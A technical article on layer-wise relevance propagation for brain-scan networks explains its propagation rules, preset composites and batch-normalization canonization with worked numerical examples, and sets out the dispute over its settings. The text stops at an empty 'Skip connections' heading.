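# Layer-wise relevance propagation on medical scans: propagation rules, canonization and settings tuned on photographs

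## What relevance maps are and why their settings matter

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the output value and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel of the input image has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tested it on photographs and handwritten digits. Researchers have since used it in medicine, including on tissue slides and brain scans.

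In a typical use on brain scans, a trained network takes a magnetic resonance image of the head, about seven million small cubes (voxels) at a resolution of one millimetre, and outputs a single number, such as an estimate of the person's age or a score for a disease. LRP turns that number into a coloured map in the shape of the brain, and the reader takes the bright regions to be the places the number came from. Whether this interpretation is justified depends partly on choices made before the map is produced: the rule that divides the number at each layer, the way the software rewrites the network, and the scaling of the scan's intensities.

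### From scan to number

A neuron in such a network multiplies each output (activation) from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. Neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. It then applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive z and replaces a negative one with zero. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so a layer in effect slides a small filter across the image.

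The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the *contribution* of neuron i to neuron j, and it can raise or lower neuron j's value. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so in the middle of the network a contribution has the same sign as its weight. This may not hold at the first layer, where the activations are the voxel values, which can be negative.

Many networks apply batch normalization between the weighted sum and the ReLU. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned constant and adds another. All four numbers stay fixed after training, so the step amounts to one multiplication and one addition, which could be merged into the neighbouring weights and biases without changing the prediction. If the step is kept separate, LRP has to propagate relevance through an extra layer.

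The meaning of the output that LRP explains depends on the task. A classifier produces a score for each class, the logit, which a final function may convert into a probability. Bach and colleagues treated a positive score as presence of the class, a negative one as absence and zero as complete uncertainty. Zero means something else in a regression network, which estimates a quantity. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), the brain-scan benchmark at the centre of the present dispute, Siegel, Cole and colleagues rescaled their regression targets by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An output of zero then stands for the average person, and LRP divides up the prediction's distance from that average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that in regression generally, positive relevance pushes the prediction higher and negative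 relevance pushes it lower. Positive relevance therefore doesn't mark the presence of an object, and negative relevance matters just as much.

The scan itself also needs scaling, because raw intensities have no fixed unit. A standardised scan has z-scored intensities, calculated by subtracting a mean from each voxel value and dividing by a standard deviation. Siegel and colleagues used a mean of 232.55 and a standard deviation of 414.41 for every scan in the pipeline with which they checked their prediction targets. A voxel with a raw value of 0 enters that network as −0.56, and one with 1,000 enters as 1.85.

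### Relevance and its conservation

A linear model's output is a sum of terms, each an input times its weight, plus a bias. The formula therefore explains the output, because each term is the amount that its input added or subtracted. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as an extension of this reading to deep networks, where many layers and nonlinear functions lie between input and output.

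*Relevance* is the share of the network's output that LRP assigns to a neuron, pixel or voxel. LRP works backward from the output neuron, whose relevance is set equal to the output. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from the layer above. Bach and colleagues required that the portions passed down from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance. The total therefore stays the same from one layer to the next, a property known as *conservation*, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output.

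Conservation fixes the sum of the relevances but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, a linear model with no bias and two inputs that contribute +5 and −3 has an output of 2. Dividing this output in proportion to the signed contributions gives relevances of 5 and −3. Dividing it in proportion to their absolute sizes gives 1.25 and 0.75. Both divisions add up to 2, but the second shows the input that lowered the output as supporting it. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to show that a division that conserves the total is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful, so they defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can meet.

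"LRP" therefore refers to a family of methods, and researchers who use it have to choose which propagation rules to apply. Many studies use a composite, a preset that assigns different rules to different layers. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied one rule to the final classification layer and another to the convolutional layers beneath it.

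Conservation is not always exact, either. Bach and colleagues noted that the bias absorbs or injects some relevance, and that the small constant that keeps one of their rules, the epsilon rule, numerically stable absorbs more. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) counts the epsilon rule among the few that fail even a relaxed version of conservation.

The last step, colouring, hides some of this. In the tissue study, the researchers rescaled each map to between −1 and 1 and coloured evidence for the class red and evidence against it blue. If the scaling divides each map by its own largest value, a very weak signal can look as bright as a strong one. Bach and colleagues warned that an image containing none of the classes may then show artefacts. They suggested using a common scale across images when the size of the scores matters.

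### Two methods for comparison

Two simpler methods serve as baselines for LRP, and both start from the gradient. The gradient of the output with respect to a voxel is the rate at which the output changes when that voxel's value changes very slightly and all others stay fixed.

Input times gradient multiplies each voxel's value by its slope. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the effect of this multiplication with two investments, where total capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to invest more. If the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, multiplying by the slopes gives 1,050 and 100, the amounts that each investment contributes to the final capital. LRP is meant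 to give this second kind of answer. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's epsilon rule reduces to input times gradient in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that, when the gradient is multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value zero can never be highlighted. If black is coded as zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises it correctly. The multiplication can also make a sharp edge in the image appear in the map when the gradients contain no edge.

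SmoothGrad, the method these researchers proposed, leaves the multiplication out and deals with a different weakness. Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a human to notice and found that the slope for a single pixel swung widely along the way, although the classification stayed correct. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this many times and average:

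SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ gradient at (x + noise), over n noisy copies.

For SmoothGrad, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's intensity range worked well on the photographs tested, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 noisy copies. Siegel and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1 and 20 copies on brain scans. The values in a SmoothGrad map do not add up to the model's output, because they measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel and do not divide the output among the pixels.

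Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckle might be an artifact of the gradient, or that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If the pixels are central, smoothing them away makes the map nicer to look at but less accurate.

### A wrong model or a wrong map

This uncertainty applies to relevance maps in general. Readers cannot tell from a map's appearance whether the network used a bright region or whether the method traced that use correctly.

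Suppose a network estimates the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, and the relevance map highlights the ventricles, the large fluid-filled spaces nearby. The map may be right, because the sizes of brain structures vary together. Siegel and colleagues point out that a network can do well by measuring the conspicuous ventricles and inferring the volume of the hippocampus from them. A faithful map should reveal this shortcut. But the network may instead have measured the hippocampus while the method put relevance in the wrong place. The map would look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether to retrain the model or discard the map.

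A map that matches expectations is no more reliable than one that doesn't. If the map had highlighted the hippocampus, a reader would probably have been satisfied, even if the network had relied on the ventricles.

A map can also correctly place relevance outside the expected region when the model uses no shortcut. In the digit experiments of Bach and colleagues, much of the evidence for a "4" lay in the blank gap at its top, since closing the gap would make it a "9". They tested this by inverting the blank pixels with the highest relevance in images of threes and fours. The score for the true digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. They concluded that an outline of the object is not always a good standard for judging a map, and did not use one for the digits.

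Relevance maps can also be misread when a network uses suppressor variables, which are inputs that are unrelated to the target by themselves but help a model cancel unwanted variation in another input. For example, to judge whether a hippocampus is abnormally small, a network may need to correct for how much the whole brain has shrunk with age, which it must estimate from other regions. A faithful method may highlight those regions, and a clinician may then mistake them for sites of disease.

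Siegel and colleagues found that different attribution methods can give opposite results for the same network. They trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared its maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis with those for matched healthy people. According to LRP, the region of the ventricles, which are often enlarged in the disease, raised the predicted age more in patients than in controls. According to SmoothGrad and input times gradient, it raised the predicted age less. Both results are plausible, since the network might mistake damage from the disease for ageing, as the first suggests, or have learned to discount that damage, as the second suggests. Siegel and colleagues hold that both cannot be true. Differences in what the methods measure do little to explain this conflict, even if, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an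 attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. Input times gradient accounts for contributions, much as LRP does, but its result agreed with SmoothGrad's.

The dispute over such results concerns LRP's settings more than its principle. Siegel and colleagues tested four widely used composites on tasks built so that the informative brain region was known in advance. The composites often highlighted unrelated regions, although they had done well at picking out objects in photographs. Input times gradient, which corresponds to LRP's most basic rule, located the right regions far better. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), who include members of the original LRP team, maintain in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* that the method gives excellent results when users follow the recommended guidelines, and note that the literature does not universally recommend the basic rule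 on its own. Yet Siegel and colleagues had taken their composites from this group's software, with its default parameters, because the literature presented composites as best practice. They suspect that the composites favour high-contrast edges or mishandle negative contributions, or that extreme z-scored intensities inflate relevance, but they did not run experiments to distinguish these causes.

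## How each rule divides relevance

LRP's rules differ mainly in how they treat positive and negative contributions to a neuron. For example, a neuron with no bias whose three inputs contribute 2, −1 and 0.5 has an output of 1.5. If its relevance is also 1.5, seven rules divide that relevance among the inputs as follows.

| Rule | Basis of the division | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1 | Input contributing 0.5 | Total |
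|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | signed contributions | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.5 | signed contributions over a larger denominator | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | signed contributions with positive weights doubled | 1.5 | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | positive and negative contributions separately | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Z-plus rule | positive contributions only | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
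| Flat rule | number of inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Box rule, range 0 to 1.5 | weighted distance from the least favourable value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The box rule also needs the inputs' values (here 1, 1 and 0.5) and weights (here 2, −1 and 1).

### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

LRP-0, the basic rule, divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, zⱼ is the sum of that neuron's contributions plus its bias, and the outer sum runs over all the neurons that input i feeds. In the example, the input contributing 2 receives 2/1.5 of the relevance, or 133 per cent, and the input contributing −1 receives −67 per cent. Each relevance equals the corresponding contribution only because the neuron's relevance equals its output. If the neuron's relevance were 3, all three values would double.

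The fractions become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 2 and −1.99 leave a sum of 0.01, so a relevance of 1 at that neuron would turn into 200 and −199 one layer down. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.5, the same relevance of 1 becomes about 3.9 and −3.9. However, some relevance is lost, because each neuron passes on only |z| / (|z| + ε) of its relevance. That fraction is three quarters for the neuron in the table and a sixth for a neuron whose output is 0.1, so the rule reduces the relevance passed on by weakly active neurons more than by strongly active ones. Anders and colleagues describe the effect as absorbing weak or contradictory explanations, and note that maps become sparser and less noisy as ε grows.

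They give 0.01 as a typical value for ε. An example in the documentation for their software package, Zennit (*Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*), sets ε to one millionth. At that value, a neuron with an output of 1.5 loses less than a millionth of its relevance, so the rule is practically the same as LRP-0.

### Why LRP-0 equals input times gradient

When LRP-0 is used in every layer of a ReLU network, the map is identical to input times gradient. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit this observation to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016. The proof works backward from the output to show that every neuron has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and gⱼ is the gradient of the network's output f with respect to aⱼ.

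1. At the output neuron, the relevance is f, the activation is f and the slope is 1, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for all neurons j in some layer. If neuron j is active, the ReLU leaves its value unchanged and aⱼ = zⱼ. The zⱼ in the denominator of LRP-0 cancels the aⱼ in Rⱼ, and neuron j passes aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ to input i.
3. If neuron j is inactive, its activation and relevance are zero and it passes nothing down. The slope of its ReLU is also zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient either.
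4. Input i therefore receives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ.

Repeating the argument down to the input shows that each voxel's relevance is its value times the slope of the output with respect to that voxel. Near-zero sums do little harm in this setting because, as the cancellation in step 2 shows, a neuron with a tiny output has correspondingly tiny relevance.

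The proof holds with biases, provided that zⱼ includes them, but relevance is no longer conserved. The fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of a neuron's relevance goes to its bias and never reaches a voxel. If the neuron in the table had a bias of 0.5, its output and relevance would be 2. Its inputs would still receive 2, −1 and 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 would stay with the bias. Over a whole network, the map adds up to the output minus the sum of each bias multiplied by the slope at its neuron. Sarpong and Commey describe FullGrad, a method that restores the total by adding these bias terms back.

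Alternatively, the bias can be left out of the denominator, so that the inputs share all of the relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* writes the rules this way, and Zennit has an option that sets the biases to zero. Total relevance is then conserved exactly, but the map no longer equals input times gradient. This difference probably explains why Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence to networks without biases.

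Leaving out the bias can also reverse the signs of the relevance scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −1.2 and the bias adds 0.5, for an output of 0.3. The contributions alone add up to −0.2, so dividing a relevance of 0.3 in proportion to them gives −1.5 to the input that raised the neuron's output and +1.8 to the input that lowered it. The normalized relevance framework excludes such cases by requiring that the shares, before normalization, have a positive sum at every neuron.

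### Why its maps look noisy

Anders and colleagues attribute the poor quality of LRP-0 maps in deep networks to noisy gradients, a problem that researchers call gradient shattering.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is a linear function of the voxels as long as no neuron switches on or off. When a neuron switches, the slopes jump, although the output changes continuously. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so each region may be tiny.

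Suppose a network has one input, and its output follows a straight line of slope 1 plus a small zigzag that repeatedly rises by 0.01 over a distance of 0.002 and falls back over the same distance. The output stays within 0.01 of the line, but its slope alternates between 6 and −4. At an input of about 1, where the output is also about 1, input times gradient therefore gives about 6 or −4, and the biases account for the difference from the output. In an image, the same effect can give neighbouring voxels large relevances of opposite sign.

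Shattering explains why a map looks speckled, but the speckles are not necessarily in the wrong place. Input times gradient, for example, did well in the benchmark by Siegel and colleagues.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The gamma rule reduces cancellation by giving extra weight to positive weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all the inputs of neuron j. With γ = 1, the contributions 2, −1 and 0.5 become 4, −1 and 1, which sum to 4. Multiplying each by 1.5/4 gives the shares in the table. The larger denominator keeps the fractions moderate. Anders and colleagues report that explanations become more stable as γ increases.

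Two familiar rules lie at the ends of the range. With γ = 0, the formula is LRP-0. For very large γ, dividing the numerator and the denominator by γ leaves aᵢ(wᵢⱼ/γ + wᵢⱼ⁺) on top, and the first term vanishes. The result is the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

In the example, the three inputs receive relevance of 1.76, −0.71 and 0.44 when γ = 0.25, and 1.25, −0.06 and 0.31 when γ = 9. As γ grows, these values approach 1.2, 0 and 0.3.

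This progression depends on non-negative activations. A negative voxel value multiplied by a positive weight makes a negative contribution, which the gamma rule enlarges. The rule can also fail at a neuron whose sum is negative. For example, contributions of 1 and −2 become 2 and −2 when γ = 1, which makes the denominator zero. Inside a ReLU network, such a neuron outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on, but the output of a regression network can be negative, so the last layer needs a different rule.

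Under the z-plus rule, each input receives between 0 and 100 per cent of a neuron's relevance, so relevance scores can't grow out of control. The rule is equivalent to Excitation Backprop, which other researchers proposed separately. Inputs that lowered the neuron's activation receive nothing, however strong they were. If the contribution of −1 in the example were −2.4, the neuron would barely fire, but the other two inputs would still receive 80 and 20 per cent of its relevance. Over many layers, the rule can also make a map nearly independent of the output it is meant to explain.

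The alpha-beta rule keeps the negative contributions but handles them separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts select the positive and negative contributions. Each denominator contains contributions of only one sign, so cancellation cannot bring it close to zero, and the rule is stable without the epsilon rule's loss of relevance. If activations are non-negative, setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs that raised the example neuron share a relevance of 3, twice the neuron's own, in the ratio 80 to 20, and the input that lowered it receives −1.5.

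*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommended α = 2 and β = 1 because these values produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", suited many networks and could show contradicting evidence. The first reason is more about how the map looks than how accurate it is.

Because α and β are fixed, the inputs that lower a neuron's output together receive its full relevance with the sign reversed, even if their effect was negligible. If the contribution of −1 in the example were −0.01, the output and the relevance would be 2.49. LRP-0 would give that input −0.01, whereas the alpha-beta rule would give it −2.49. The sum of the absolute relevances can also triple at each layer, since the positive shares total twice the neuron's relevance and the negative shares total the same amount as its relevance. Conservation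 fixes only the signed total, so it does not limit this growth, but cancellation between neurons does in practice.

### Rules for the first layer

The flat rule gives each of a neuron's n inputs the same share:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ / n

The flat rule ignores both activations and weights, so it amounts to skipping the layer. Researchers use it near the input to control how coarse the map is, or to compare networks whose first filters differ in size. The rule loses detail, however. A three-dimensional filter that is seven voxels on each side covers 343 voxels, and each receives the same share of the neuron's relevance, whether it lies in tissue or in the empty background.

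The box rule is for inputs with a known lowest value l and highest value h, such as the pixels of a photograph:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The numerator measures how far an input lies from the value that would have lowered the neuron most. This is the lowest possible value for a positive weight and the highest for a negative weight. In the example, the numerators are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3, so the shares are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The input that contributed −1 receives positive relevance because it could have reduced the neuron by 1.5 but reduced it by only 1. This positive share can easily be mistaken for a sign that the input raised the output. The shares also depend on the chosen bounds, and scans, unlike photographs, have no natural bounds.

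Both rules can assign relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, which input times gradient cannot do.

### Which rules conserve relevance

The normalized relevance framework expresses a rule as a matrix. Each column lists the fractions of one upper-layer neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. If every column adds up to 1, the layer conserves relevance. If the columns all add up to some other positive constant, the layer only rescales the map, and a later normalization can undo the change.

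The gamma, z-plus, flat and box rules conserve relevance because the fractions into which they divide each neuron's relevance add up to 1. The alpha-beta rule also conserves it when α − β = 1. For other values of α and β, the fractions add up to α − β for every neuron, so only the scale changes. Under the epsilon rule, they add up to z/(z + ε), which varies from neuron to neuron, so the rule changes the relative importance of neurons as well as the total.

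These results leave out biases, and the one for the alpha-beta rule also assumes that each neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If all of a neuron's inputs contribute positively, the negative term is zero, so with α = 2 the inputs receive twice the neuron's relevance. Neurons in the same layer that have contributions of both signs still pass on the correct amount.

The framework allows propagation to start from either the network's output or 1, and describes the difference as one of scale. Zennit's examples start from 1. For a classifier with a positive score, the choice only changes the map's scale. In regression, the output can be negative, for instance when a brain structure is smaller than average, and starting from 1 then reverses the signs of the map compared with starting from the output.

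### The Taylor justification and its critics

The first LRP rules were heuristic. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) supplied a theory for choosing among them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope multiplied by the distance from that point. If the function is zero there, the point is called a root point, and the approximation is a sum with one term per input. These terms can serve as relevances. Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately, because expanding the whole network at once would run into the shattered gradients described above, and suitable root points would be hard to find.

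For a ReLU neuron, with ã as the root point and the bias treated as one more input, the expansion gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − ãᵢ) / Σₖ wₖⱼ(aₖ − ãₖ) · Rⱼ

A reference point of zero gives LRP-0. The z-plus rule comes from reducing only the inputs that raise the neuron's output, all by the same proportion, until the output reaches zero. In the example, a 60 per cent reduction lowers the positive contributions from 2 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, which the contribution of −1 cancels. The amounts removed, 1.2 and 0.3, are the z-plus relevances. The box rule comes from moving every input towards the permitted value that lowers the output most, and in the example the output reaches zero halfway there.

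According to Anders and colleagues, the epsilon and gamma rules can also be derived by choosing suitable reference points. The alpha-beta rule can be derived only for α = 1 and β = 0, so the theory does not support the popular setting of α = 2 and β = 1. The flat rule cannot be derived this way.

The expansion can continue down the network only if each neuron's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor. Samek and colleagues show that relevance has this form after a z-plus step. They argue that the factor is nearly constant because a single activation affects it only weakly, through two nested sums.

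Sixt and Landgraf dispute that deep Taylor decomposition guarantees much. Montavon and colleagues had acknowledged that the root point is a free choice, and Sixt and Landgraf proved how much the result depends on it when the expansion is repeated over several layers. Each step differentiates the relevance from the layer above, which depends on the root point chosen there. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the result is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, which closely resembles input times gradient. If they move with the input, as they do under the z-plus rule, the result also depends on how fast they move, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result comparable to that of the Shapley value, which is the only way of dividing credit in game theory that satisfies a certain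 set of four axioms.

Sixt and Landgraf also question whether the root points are valid. The expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. This is easy to arrange for a single neuron, since the root can sit just on the active side of zero, but in a deep network many other neurons may switch on or off between the input and the root. The standard procedure does not check for this, and in a small fully connected network they found that a substantial number of root points lay outside the region. There is little reason to expect deeper networks to do better if their linear regions are even smaller.

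The derivation of z-plus maps cannot replace testing them, and it gives no independent reason to trust them more than LRP-0 maps, although this does not prove that z-plus maps are wrong.

### How the presets combine the rules

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network, and Anders and colleagues consider the resulting explanations inferior. The four Zennit presets that Siegel and colleagues applied to brain scans differ in only two places.

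| Preset | First convolution | Other convolutions | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | z-plus | z-plus | epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z-plus | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | alpha 2, beta 1 | alpha 2, beta 1 | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | flat | alpha 2, beta 1 | epsilon |

The epsilon rule is used near the end of the network, where there are few neurons and each is likely to mix several concepts. It can handle this mixing because it stays close to the network's actual calculation, and its small constant keeps it stable. In the convolutional layers, the z-plus rule suppresses the noise that LRP-0 would accumulate over many layers. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 is meant to give the same stability while still showing opposing evidence. The flat rule in the first layer makes the map smoother but less detailed.

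The epsilon rule has a small role in the ResNet-50 that Siegel and colleagues used, even though all four names begin with "Epsilon". The network has 49 convolutional layers on its main path and one fully connected layer, so the rule for the convolutions largely determines where relevance ends up.

The last layer determines the signs of the relevance that enters the convolutions. Suppose two features contribute 1.4 and −0.9 to a regression output of 0.5. The epsilon rule gives them relevances of about 1.4 and −0.9. Under EpsilonPlus, the inputs that activated the second feature then share −0.9, so the map can contain negative relevance even though the z-plus rule leaves out negative contributions. The inputs that reduced the second feature's activation, and so raised the prediction, receive no relevance from it. Under EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, the inputs that activated the feature share −1.8, and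 those that reduced its activation share +0.9.

The presets also cover layers without weights. Zennit passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, divides it at sums and average-pooling layers in proportion to each input's contribution, and sends it to the largest input at max-pooling layers. Where a preset has no rule for a layer, Zennit uses the ordinary gradient. It does this for batch normalization unless it first merges that step into a neighbouring convolution, so the same network can yield different maps with and without the merge.

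## What canonization changes before relevance is propagated

*Canonization* rewrites a network into a form to which LRP's rules apply properly, without changing any of its predictions. Its main step is merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer, which can move relevance from one input to another.

### One function, several maps

An attribution method is *implementation invariant* if it produces the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients have this property because they depend only on how the output responds to small changes in the input. Input times gradient and SmoothGrad also have it because they are computed from gradients.

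LRP generally lacks implementation invariance. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the way LRP passes messages from neuron to neuron, which makes the result depend on the network's structure.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 3 and −1. Their weighted sum is 2. A normalization then multiplies the sum by a scale of −1 and adds a shift of 3, so the output is 1. The two steps can be folded into one, with weights −3 and 1 and a bias of 3, and the output is still 1. If the output's relevance is 1 and the z-plus rule divides it among the inputs, the result depends on how the normalization is treated:

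| Treatment of the normalization | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance passes through unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance is multiplied by the scale, as a gradient would be | −1 | 0 |
| LRP-0 divides relevance between the sum and the shift | −2 | 0 |
| Folded, bias left out of the division | 0 | 1 |
| Folded, bias counted as a positive contribution | 0 | 0.25 |

Raising the first input by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The first row therefore shows relevance assigned to the input that lowered the output. With folding, the relevance goes to the input that raised the output, although three quarters of it may go to the bias.

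The negative scale causes the reversal. A positive scale would cancel out of the z-plus shares because it multiplies all the weights by the same number. Passing relevance through unchanged would give the same result as folding, provided the bias is left out. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative scale swaps the two inputs' relevances, from 2 and −1 without folding to −1 and 2 with it.

LRP-0 avoids the problem if it is also applied to the normalization and keeps biases in its denominators. The sum then receives a relevance of −2, which LRP-0 divides into −3 and 1. The folded network and input times gradient give the same values.

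Canonization does not make the other rules fully invariant, because networks that compute the same function can still differ in ways that folding cannot remove. For example, suppose one network outputs its first input, x₁, directly, and another computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then outputs h₁ − h₂. For non-negative inputs, both networks give the same output. When both inputs are 1, the z-plus rule assigns x₁ all the relevance in the first network but only half in the second, because it leaves out the subtraction that cancels x₂. LRP-0 assigns x₁ all the relevance in both networks.

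### Folding into the layer before or after

Once training is over, batch normalization computes

BN(x) = w_BN · (x − μ) / √(v + δ) + b_BN

where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, δ is a small constant, and w_BN and b_BN are learned. Writing s for w_BN / √(v + δ) and t for b_BN − sμ reduces this to BN(x) = sx + t.

If a linear layer comes first, substitution gives

BN(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b) = Σᵢ (swᵢ)xᵢ + (sb + t)

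so the folded layer has weights swᵢ and bias sb + t. A convolution is also a linear layer, and batch normalization uses one s and one t for each of its channels, so the formula applies unchanged. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, three families of image classifiers, normalize directly after their convolutions and can be folded this way.

Zennit automates this fold. It finds each normalization that directly follows a linear layer, then temporarily rewrites the linear layer's parameters and makes the normalization do nothing. The search follows the order in which the programmer registered the layers, and it detects an activation function only if the code defines it as a layer. If a ReLU between the convolution and the normalization is an ordinary function call, Zennit could merge the two across it and change the network's output. Comparing outputs before and after canonization would reveal this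 error.

If the normalization comes before the linear layer, each input has its own scale and shift:

Σᵢ wᵢ(sᵢxᵢ + tᵢ) + b = Σᵢ (wᵢsᵢ)xᵢ + (b + Σᵢ wᵢtᵢ)

Folding the normalization into the next layer multiplies each weight wᵢ by the normalization's scale sᵢ and makes the shifts part of the bias. This also helps when the normalization follows a ReLU. The z-plus and gamma rules assume non-negative inputs, but the shift can make activations negative. The folded layer avoids this by taking the ReLU's outputs directly.

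In Relation Networks, which answer questions about images, the last normalization must be folded into the fully connected layer that follows it. Only 48 of that layer's 180 inputs come from the image, and the rest are coordinates and an encoding of the question. Pahde and colleagues therefore rescale only the weights for the 48 image inputs. A medical network that joins scan features to a patient's age or sex would need the same selective rescaling.

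Padding complicates the second fold. Convolutions often pad an image with zeros so that the filter can reach its edges. The original network adds these zeros after normalization, so they never receive the shift, and the folded bias must include the shift only where the filter covers real pixels. Pahde and colleagues give an example with a 2 × 2 filter of ones and a shift of 1. The folded bias is 1 at the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the interior. A standard convolution cannot represent these differences because it stores a single bias per channel. The biases are the same for every image, however, so they can be computed once by passing a constant image through the layer. In three dimensions, a 3 × 3 × 3 filter of ones with the same shift and one layer of padding would have biases of 8 at the corners, 12 along the edges, 18 on the faces and 27 inside.

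### DenseNets and the thresholded ReLU

In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, normalizes them, and applies a ReLU and then a convolution. The normalization cannot be folded into the earlier convolutions, because their outputs also feed other layers that normalize them differently. It cannot be folded directly into the convolution that follows either, because the ReLU comes between them.

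Pahde and colleagues swap the order of the normalization and the ReLU. The normalized value sx + t crosses zero at x = −t/s, a threshold they call z. When s is positive, replacing every x below z with z and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing and then applying the ReLU. When s is negative, the same holds for replacing every x above z. For example, if s = −1 and t = 3, then z is 3. An input of 2 is unchanged and normalizes to 1, while an input of 5 becomes 3 and normalizes to 0. (The published formula compares x with −z when s is negative. This is apparently a misprint, since it would turn the input of 2 into 0 instead of 1.) After the swap, the normalization is next to the convolution and can be folded into it.

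The function is unchanged, but an inactive neuron now outputs z instead of zero. Suppose s = 1 and t = −2, so z = 2, and the next weight is 1. An input of 1 contributed nothing in the original network. In the rewritten network, it becomes 2 and contributes 2, which a bias of −2 cancels. A rule that leaves out the bias will give this neuron relevance even though its ReLU was off. The canonical form of a DenseNet is therefore less clean than that of a VGG or ResNet, where inactive neurons still output zero.

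### Skip connections

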